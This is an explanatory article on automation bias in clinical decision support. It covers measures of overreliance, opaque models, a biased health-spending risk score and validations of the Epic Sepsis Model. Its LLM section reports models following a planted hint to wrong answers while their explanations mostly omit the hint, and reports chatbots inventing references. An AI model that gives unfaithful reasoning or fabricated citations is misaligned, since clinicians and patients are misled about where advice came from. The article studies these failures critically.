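# Automation bias and the difficulty of evaluating AI recommendations in clinical work

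## What is automation bias, and how is it measured in medicine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other available information contradicts it. In medicine, it concerns clinicians who use clinical decision support software, which gives them alerts, scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions about a patient but does not make the decision for them.

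Suppose a pathologist examines tissue from a patient's tumour and estimates that 20% of the cells are cancer cells. The DNA sequencing test planned for the tumour needs at least 25%, so she is inclined to ask for a better sample. Then an AI program's estimate of 35% appears beside the image. She looks again, settles on 30% and releases the tissue for sequencing. If her first estimate was correct, the test may miss a mutation, and her colleagues may choose the patient's treatment based on a false negative result.

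In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology professionals this kind of task on 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, the participant and the model both placed the sample on the wrong side of the 25% line, although the participant had placed it on the correct side when working alone.

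The pathologist in the example makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a small tumour in a part of the scan that the software left unmarked. Commission errors can happen even when the correct information is visible. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. The order was for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed the mismatch but trusted the screen. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped.

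Researchers who study AI advice mostly count two slightly different errors. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Calibrated reliance, which many authors call appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is likely to be right and questioning it when it is likely to be wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) states that good outcomes require avoiding both errors. A clinician who refuses all advice never over-relies on it, but she also gets no benefit from the problems the software could have caught. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes the working habit behind calibrated reliance. The clinician thinks of possible diagnoses before she looks at the software's answer, weighs that answer alongside her other findings, and investigates when it differs from her own view.

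How often people accept wrong suggestions is an imperfect measure of how often they fail to check them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well although they are merely complying. Conversely, a clinician can check with care, find a wrong suggestion plausible and accept it, and the researcher will score that as overreliance. Experiments usually record decisions but seldom the checking that came before them, so a published "rate of automation bias" is often, strictly, a rate of overreliance.

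### From the cockpit to the clinic

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied how pilots use automated aids, introduced the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Omission and commission errors come from the same definition. In a discussion of chatbots in infectious disease care, *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka's explanation that people make less effort when they have an automated cue, and so are less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have.

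The automation researcher Raja Parasuraman and his coauthor Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse." In a 2010 review of the field, he and Manzey treated automation bias as overlapping with complacency, in which an operator busy with other tasks stops monitoring a machine that has so far been reliable. Automation bias doesn't require a competing task, and the pathologist with the 35% on her screen had none.

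The main early survey for medicine is *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011, though usually cited as 2012, the year of its print issue). Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the search and results in full. She started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, from aviation and other fields as well as healthcare. In most of them, people performed better overall with decision support than without. Few of the researchers had set out to study the effects of wrong advice, and the relevant numbers were often by-products of studies with another aim. Even the aviation findings disagreed about which type of error was more common. Mosier and colleagues (1997) reported an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors, while Skitka and colleagues found more commission than omission errors in two studies.

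Goddard judged four healthcare studies similar enough to pool. Three concerned electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that many machines interpret automatically. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders. Participants made the error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%) with the faulty computer output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), a relative increase of about a quarter in the risk of a wrong decision. The four studies date from 1995 to 2009, and the figure is a weak guide to how a radiologist will respond to a modern image model or a physician to a chatbot.

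Goddard also collected studies of what she calls negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the software and switches to a wrong one. These made up 6% to 11% of cases in four studies. She considers them the clearest measure of automation bias, because a clinician who is wrong after receiving wrong advice may already have been wrong.

### What the advice looks like

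A laboratory analyser gives a clinician a value to interpret, whereas decision support, as Sánchez notes, supplies the interpretation itself. Computer-aided detection software highlights a suspicious spot on a mammogram or a possible polyp on live colonoscopy video, and the clinician decides what it is. Other programs name a category, as an ECG machine does when it prints "atrial fibrillation" above the tracing. A risk score estimates the chance of a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert interrupts the clinician's work, for instance when a new prescription conflicts with an old one. The newest form of decision support is free text from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can give a physician a list of possible diagnoses with a short reason for each.

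These forms differ in how much time, effort and knowledge a clinician needs to check a recommendation independently. A clinician can check a mark on an image by looking at the image again, but a risk score that a model computes from a long patient record is much harder to reconstruct at the bedside. The forms can also lead to different errors. When software marks images or issues alerts, clinicians can easily read the absence of a mark or alert as an all-clear, which can lead to omission errors.

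Three measures describe how good a system's marks, alerts and yes-or-no categories are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease, it flags 9 of those 10 and also 99 of the 990 without it. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%, so a clinician who dismisses an alert will usually be right.

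Researchers apply the same measures to the clinician who uses the system. A radiologist's specificity falls if she acts on the system's false marks, and her sensitivity falls if she neglects areas it left unmarked. When clinicians answer in free text, researchers rely on human judges instead, because physicians can word the same diagnosis differently or give several diagnoses.

### Three ways to run the experiment

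Much of the research on clinicians and AI advice uses vignettes, which are written patient cases. The researcher knows the correct answer and can plant wrong advice without harming anyone. But the clinician cannot go back to the patient for more information, and nobody suffers if she is careless. With either vignettes or images, researchers mostly make one of three comparisons, and they often combine them.

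Some studies compare the same clinician before and after advice: the clinician commits to an answer, sees the advice and may revise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 used some version of this sequence. Of the three comparisons, only this one lets researchers see a particular answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The sequence is somewhat artificial, since in practice the advice often appears with the case and the clinician never commits to a view of her own. People also change their minds on a second look even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues had every participant work alone first and then with AI. Estimates of tumour cell percentage are notoriously variable, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes might have occurred anyway.

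When the answer is a number, the same design yields a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing 35% has a weight of 10/15, or 0.67. A weight of zero would mean that she ignored the advice, and one that she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues used a closely related formula and found an average of 0.51. A high weight doesn't prove bias, because moving towards good advice is sensible. The more worrying result in their data is that participants still moved towards poor advice, though less strongly.

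A second comparison looks at how clinicians respond when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, lists thirteen studies that report results separately for right and wrong advice. Wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, although participants agreed with it less often than with right advice. Researchers have used this comparison with mammogram readers and with physicians who consult a chatbot to test whether they can tell good advice from bad. The comparison can mislead if the AI errs mainly on hard cases, which clinicians would also get wrong alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing right advice to some participants and wrong advice to others on the same case. If researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, the experiment can't measure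 a system's net benefit.

The third comparison is between advice and no advice, and it supplies the baseline that the second one lacks. In a 2009 ECG study by Southern, one of those Goddard pooled, 17 of 56 resident doctors who saw an incorrect computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Of the 49 residents who saw the tracing without the reading, 5 made the same recommendation, which shows how often doctors would have made the mistake unprompted.

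Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included this baseline in a trial of an LLM assistant. Thirteen family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations with the suggestion visible and 39% with it hidden, after statistical adjustment. The difference could be due to chance (P = .09), and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Physicians often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion, so treating the whole 56% as overreliance would overstate the problem.

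When the two groups in the third comparison consist of different clinicians or different cases, the comparison yields only averages. If advice corrects some answers and makes others wrong, the researcher can see the net effect but not how many answers changed in each direction.

Questionnaires about trust cannot replace measuring whether clinicians accept wrong recommendations. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them.

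### One hundred cases

In an invented example, a clinician judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right alone. She then sees advice from an AI that is also right on 80, though not the same 80. Of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, she had 15 right, and she changes 6 of those to the wrong answer. Of the 20 she had wrong, the AI gets 15 right, and she corrects 9 of those. Her other answers stay the same, so she ends with 80 − 6 + 9 = 83 correct.

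Comparing her results with and without advice would show a gain of three percentage points. Comparing her results with right and wrong advice would look far more alarming, because she was correct in 74 of the 80 cases where the AI was right (93%) and 9 of the 20 where it was wrong (45%). Part of that gap comes from the cases themselves, since without advice she scored 81% on the first set and 75% on the second.

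Her overreliance has no single rate. All the figures below describe the same clinician on the same day.

| What the researcher counts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed to wrong, out of all cases | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| The same changes, out of cases she had right alone | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |
| The same changes, out of cases with wrong advice | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| The same changes, out of cases with wrong advice that she had right alone | 6 of 15 | 40% |
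| Wrong final answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The last row includes 5 cases that she and the AI both had wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of their 22 experiments counted such cases as overreliance, which they call the traditional view. Nearly all the others used a newer pair of measures that excludes these cases: the share of wrong advice that people resist when they were initially right, and the share of right advice that they accept when they were initially wrong. This clinician scores 9 of 15, or 60%, on both. Some researchers report how often people agree with the AI (85 cases here) or how often they switch (15 cases), but neither figure separates the 6 harmful switches from the 9 helpful ones. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on a common measure. Of their 22 experiments, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, on tasks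 that were mostly not medical.

The 40% measures how easily wrong advice overturns this clinician's correct judgement. The 6% depends just as much on how often the AI is wrong. If a better AI were wrong on only 5 of the cases she had right, and her habits stayed the same, she would change 2 correct answers to wrong ones in 100 cases. Her rate would drop from 6% to 2% without her becoming any more careful.

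Published rates can therefore agree by accident. Rosbach and colleagues report 38 harmful changes in 560 assessments as an automation bias rate of about 7%, and note that this fits the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review. Both figures use all cases as the denominator, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. But in a 2005 study by Westbrook, one of those behind Goddard's range, clinicians answered only 29% of the questions correctly before they used the system, and 7% of all cases went from right to wrong. They lost about a quarter of their correct answers, compared with 7.5% in the invented example, which has almost the same overall rate. To correct for such differences, a reader would need to know how often the advice was wrong, and Goddard found that the studies in her review rarely stated this.

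## Why is it hard to see how an AI recommendation was produced?

The clinician with the 100 cases would have done better if she had changed her mind only when the AI was right. One way to judge whether it is right is to look at how it reached its answer, as she might ask a colleague why he suspects a blood clot in the lung. Four things make this difficult with AI. The calculation inside the model has no clinical meaning, the vendor may keep the details secret, the score may predict something other than its name suggests, and a chatbot's account of its reasoning is itself generated text.

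### Learned weights

Some decision tools are easy to follow. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor who sees a score of 3 can check which three factors produced it. If she knows that the patient's confusion comes from long-standing dementia, she can discount that point.

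A neural network, the type of model behind LLMs and modern image-reading software, has no such points. It starts from numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in a chest X-ray. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

unit output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

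Each layer of the network passes its outputs to the next, and after many layers a final unit gives a number such as 0.83 for pneumonia. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the correct answer for each example and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training keeps any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not a radiologist would recognise it as a reason for the diagnosis.

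Even if a vendor published every weight in its network, a radiologist would not find one for "fluid in the left lower lung". If the network uses that information at all, it is probably spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. The network may instead have learned a shortcut. If the hospitals that supplied the training images used portable X-ray machines mainly for their sickest patients, traces of the portable machine in an image would help to predict pneumonia. A pneumonia score of 0.83 based on those traces would look the same to the radiologist as one based on fluid in the lung.

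Developers often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that software generates afterwards, such as a heat map over an X-ray. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of two common methods, LIME and SHAP. Both estimate which inputs influenced a prediction most, but neither shows what the model has learned about how those inputs relate to the disease. Similarly, a heat map that highlights the lower left lung shows the radiologist where to look, but not whether the model responded to fluid, a rib or a flaw in the image.

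### Trade secrets

A clinician would have less need to understand the model's weights if she knew how the vendor had built and tested the system. She could check the training data to see whether it included patients like hers. A list of inputs would help her avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, if a bleeding-risk score already includes the patient's low platelet count, she can't treat that count as independent confirmation of the score. She could use test results for each type of patient to estimate how often to expect a mistake.

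Vendors may withhold a system's training data, its method and the quantity it predicts. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues note in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that algorithms in large-scale use are typically proprietary, so independent researchers have to study them from the outside. These researchers can often document that a system treats two groups differently, but without the withheld information they can only guess why.

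Obermeyer and colleagues had rare access to the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial algorithm, but their published study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* pointed out. A doctor therefore could not tell from the study whether her own hospital used the product. Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to the magazine.

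### A score that predicts something else

The algorithm in that audit helped US health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like it to roughly 200 million people a year. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and considered whether the patient would benefit.

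The researchers obtained scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Measurements in the records also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

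The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The developer had used health care spending as a stand-in for health needs, and the score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care that affect even insured patients, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. Because of this spending gap, the score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, and a vendor that tested it only against spending would have found little wrong.

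The paper contains two easily confused estimates of how much this mattered. For one, the researchers left the algorithm unchanged and simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

For the other estimate, they trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A better label nearly doubled the share. None of the retrained models came close to the 46.5%, which comes from an idealised selection.

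Doctors could have corrected the score, since they considered patients for enrolment individually. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. A random draw from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference easily explained by chance (P = .83), whereas choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the researchers could not observe, so the comparison is an imperfect measure of how much doctors deferred to the score. Still, a doctor who considers one patient at a time would have difficulty noticing a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients.

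In the closing pages of their paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Obermeyer and colleagues report that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed what the model predicted to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same type of model and the same inputs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Publishing the model's weights would not have exposed the original problem unless the manufacturer had also disclosed what the model predicted.

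### Reasons that an LLM writes

An LLM can explain a diagnosis in plain language, but the explanation may not show how the model produced it. The model generates both the diagnosis and the reasons piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far. Reasons written after the diagnosis therefore cannot have led to it. Reasons written first, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence the diagnosis, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

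Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what actually drove the answer, which is different from being correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates the difference with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. She may do well in multiple-choice exams, but her reasoning is wrong when the answer depends on a subtle ECG finding, and it will lead her to wrong answers when the pattern changes.

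To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change the input and observe what happens to the answer, because reading the explanation closely won't settle the question. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt can steer a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justified answers after the fact on realistic questions without planted cues, at rates that varied widely between models.

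Afolabi and colleagues ran such tests on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then blanked out one stated reasoning step at a time and ran the model again, and only about 10% of the steps affected the answer. The other steps may still have contributed, because a model can work out a missing step again or reach the same diagnosis from the steps that remain. The researchers also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

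Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, GPT-5 chose it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time and the other two models' almost never did, although the automated search may have missed subtle mentions. An explanation that leaves out the hint misleads the reader about where the answer came from, even if going along with a confident user is perhaps excusable. If a suspicion that a physician types into her question has the same effect, she may get it back with medical reasons attached and mistake it for a second opinion.

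Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, but the models hardly ever chose B when it was wrong.

Asking the model the same question again is not a reliable way to check its reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, which evaluated several models on 150 exam questions, concludes that answers can agree even when the reasoning given for them differs or the model added it afterwards.

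A model's stated reasons do carry information about how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, its explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. With the best models' explanations, about a third of the predictions that had been wrong became right. But the paper also reports a highly misleading explanation from a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a clinician who sees a single answer cannot tell whether its explanation is misleading.

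### References that an LLM supplies

Citations seem easier to check, since a reader can look up whether a source exists. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians' satisfaction with LLM answers tracked the quality of the references. At Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, five physicians put 25 real treatment dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medical use, and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and received four unlabeled answers to each. Three came from the same systems, and a human researcher wrote the fourth without using an LLM.

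A researcher who did not know the source or ratings of the answers checked their references. Of the 1,344 references in the LLM answers, 298 (22%) did not exist. The share was highest for o1, at 65%, and zero for OpenEvidence. The researchers judged about one in eight of the real references irrelevant, because the content did not match the passage that cited it or did not bear on the dilemma.

The physicians' satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references, and their median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages. They did rate the human answers, whose references all existed, higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall (P = .10).

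Ben Shitrit and colleagues see possible automation bias here, but their study cannot establish it. The physicians rated qualities such as clarity, length and time saved, but the reported measures do not include whether they opened any references. The study also did not assess whether the answers were clinically correct, so it is unclear whether the satisfied physicians had received bad advice. The study was small, and several authors work for its sponsor, although a blinded researcher analyzed the data.

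### The cost of checking

A clinician who can't see how a recommendation was produced can still check the recommendation itself. The time, effort and knowledge this takes depend on what is being recommended. An endoscopist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis may have to review the history, examination and test results and weigh the alternatives, which is much the same work as making the diagnosis herself.

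References also take time to check. In the blinded stage of the Soroka study, the LLM answers contained about 15 references each. At two minutes per reference, a physician would need half an hour to check one answer, and would then know only whether the sources were real and relevant.

In principle, a check is worth making when

p × d × h > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, h the harm this would prevent and c the verification cost, measured on the same scale as the harm. Opacity makes the left side hard to estimate. The clinician seldom knows p for the patient in front of her, and d is low if all she can do is reread the model's own reasons. The formula also implies that leaving some advice unchecked can be sensible.

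Clinicians may accept more wrong advice when it takes more effort to check, but this is a hypothesis when comparing marked images with proposed diagnoses. Comparing results from separate studies of the two would not test it, because the studies differ in their clinicians, their cases and how often the AI is wrong. A direct test would give clinicians the same advice on the same cases and vary only the effort needed to check it.

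The effort needed to check a recommendation also depends on which error the clinician is looking for. An endoscopist can dismiss a false mark in seconds but must inspect the whole bowel to find a polyp that the software missed. An unexpected diagnosis from a chatbot can be easy to check if a single blood test would confirm it or rule it out.

### The comparison with drugs and tests

One objection to this concern is that doctors have never had to know how all their tools work. They prescribed paracetamol and lithium for decades without an agreed explanation of how either drug works, and few could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order. On this view, an AI system needs good evidence that it works, and understanding how it works matters little.

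The evidence for drugs comes mainly from randomised trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. Regulators review the results, and doctors continue to report side effects after approval. Researchers validate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Laboratories then keep checking their analysers with samples of known value.

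AI systems can also be tested in trials. Sánchez describes a trial of software that detects diabetic damage to the retina without a specialist reviewing the images. In 900 people with diabetes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. A clinic can use these figures without knowing the model's weights.

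Validation works well for the problem of unreadable weights, at least for a system with one defined task, but it helps less with the other obstacles. Clinicians can rely on validation only if the vendor lets them see it, and the health spending algorithm would have passed a test against the wrong outcome. An LLM that answers any question in free text has no single sensitivity figure to report.

Clinicians can also learn from a trial how often to expect errors, but not which results are wrong. The retina software, for example, misses about 13 of every 100 people who have the damage it looks for. Doctors face the same uncertainty with a blood test, but they can usually weigh the result against the patient's other findings. With an AI recommendation, they may not know which of those findings the software already used.

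## Why is it hard to tell whether a recommendation fits the patient and the hospital?

A doctor could know exactly how a vendor built and tested a model and still not know whether to trust its advice about a particular patient. The vendor tested it on other people, often at other hospitals. The patient may also have told the doctor something that was never entered into the computer.

### Different patients, different equipment

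Dataset shift is a difference between the patients or practices in a model's training data and those at the place that uses it. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a case at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, where 27.9% of the X-rays were abnormal, compared with 48.4% in the training data. The training images came from two types of X-ray equipment, and the hospital used only one of them. The system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Some of that drop would be expected even if the system read each image as well as before, because positive predictive value falls when fewer images are abnormal. Many of the abnormal images it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples.

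Algorithms often lose accuracy on data from elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on such data and nearly a quarter were substantially less accurate. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition for software that classifies skin lesions. The best entry's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard. The paper warns that software may give a confident answer about an unfamiliar image when it would be safer to give none, so the dermatologist may see no sign that anything is wrong.

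Patients also differ within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* tested which clinical measurements were statistically associated with sepsis in nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the measurements were associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. The gap may partly reflect how many patients each service treated, since an association is easier to detect in a larger group. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only measurement associated with sepsis in all nine services. Machine learning models handled these differences better than fixed-rule scores.

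### The Epic Sepsis Model

Treating sepsis early saves lives, but the first signs of sepsis are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to give clinicians an early warning. The model calculated a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and the software could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

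*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known independent test, appeared three years later. It examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning there was a 63% chance that it scored a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

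At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its specificity was 83%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it flagged. They had not done so for the other 183, who made up about one in 38 flagged stays.

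Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and it set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As with the health spending score, part of the problem was what the developer had trained the model to predict. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study's conclusions. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

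The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case and found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* mentions a suspected reason, which is that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

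### What the record contains and what it leaves out

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often starts antibiotics. Both actions go into the electronic record, where a model can use them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a study of how this affected the first version's scores for 77,000 adults at the same medical centre. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

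Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who orders a culture and then sees the score rise could take this as confirmation, although her order may have raised it. The warning can also come too late to be useful. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

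Other facts never reach the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the inputs to the second version of Epic's sepsis model include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures. They do not include the free text of clinical notes, where a doctor would record that a man's daughter says he has been confused since breakfast. If another hospital gave him antibiotics before his transfer and nobody entered them as a structured item, the score won't reflect those either. The Vietnamese X-ray study suggests that a similar problem may arise with images, because radiologists in practice had clinical information that the system lacked.

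A recommendation may also conflict with a patient's goals of care, meaning what she wants treatment to achieve and what she would refuse. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has decided against intensive care and wants to go home. A sepsis alert about her may be accurate, but the usual aggressive treatment may still be wrong for her. Researchers who validate the model will count the alert as a success. Sánchez proposes, as a hypothesis, that clinicians can draw out such preferences while software works only on digitised data.

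### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The 2021 results therefore don't assess Epic's current product, but they remain relevant to hospitals that still use the old version.

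*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same systems. The new version also improved on the first version's worst weakness, with an AUC that was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

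The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study missed untreated cases. Staff also saw the alerts, and if an alert prompted those orders, the model would look more accurate than it was. Rates of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this affected 30% of sepsis cases, and the study left them out.

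Results also differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia a threshold of 37. With those settings, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Positive predictive value ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which is more common at hospitals that treat the most complex cases.

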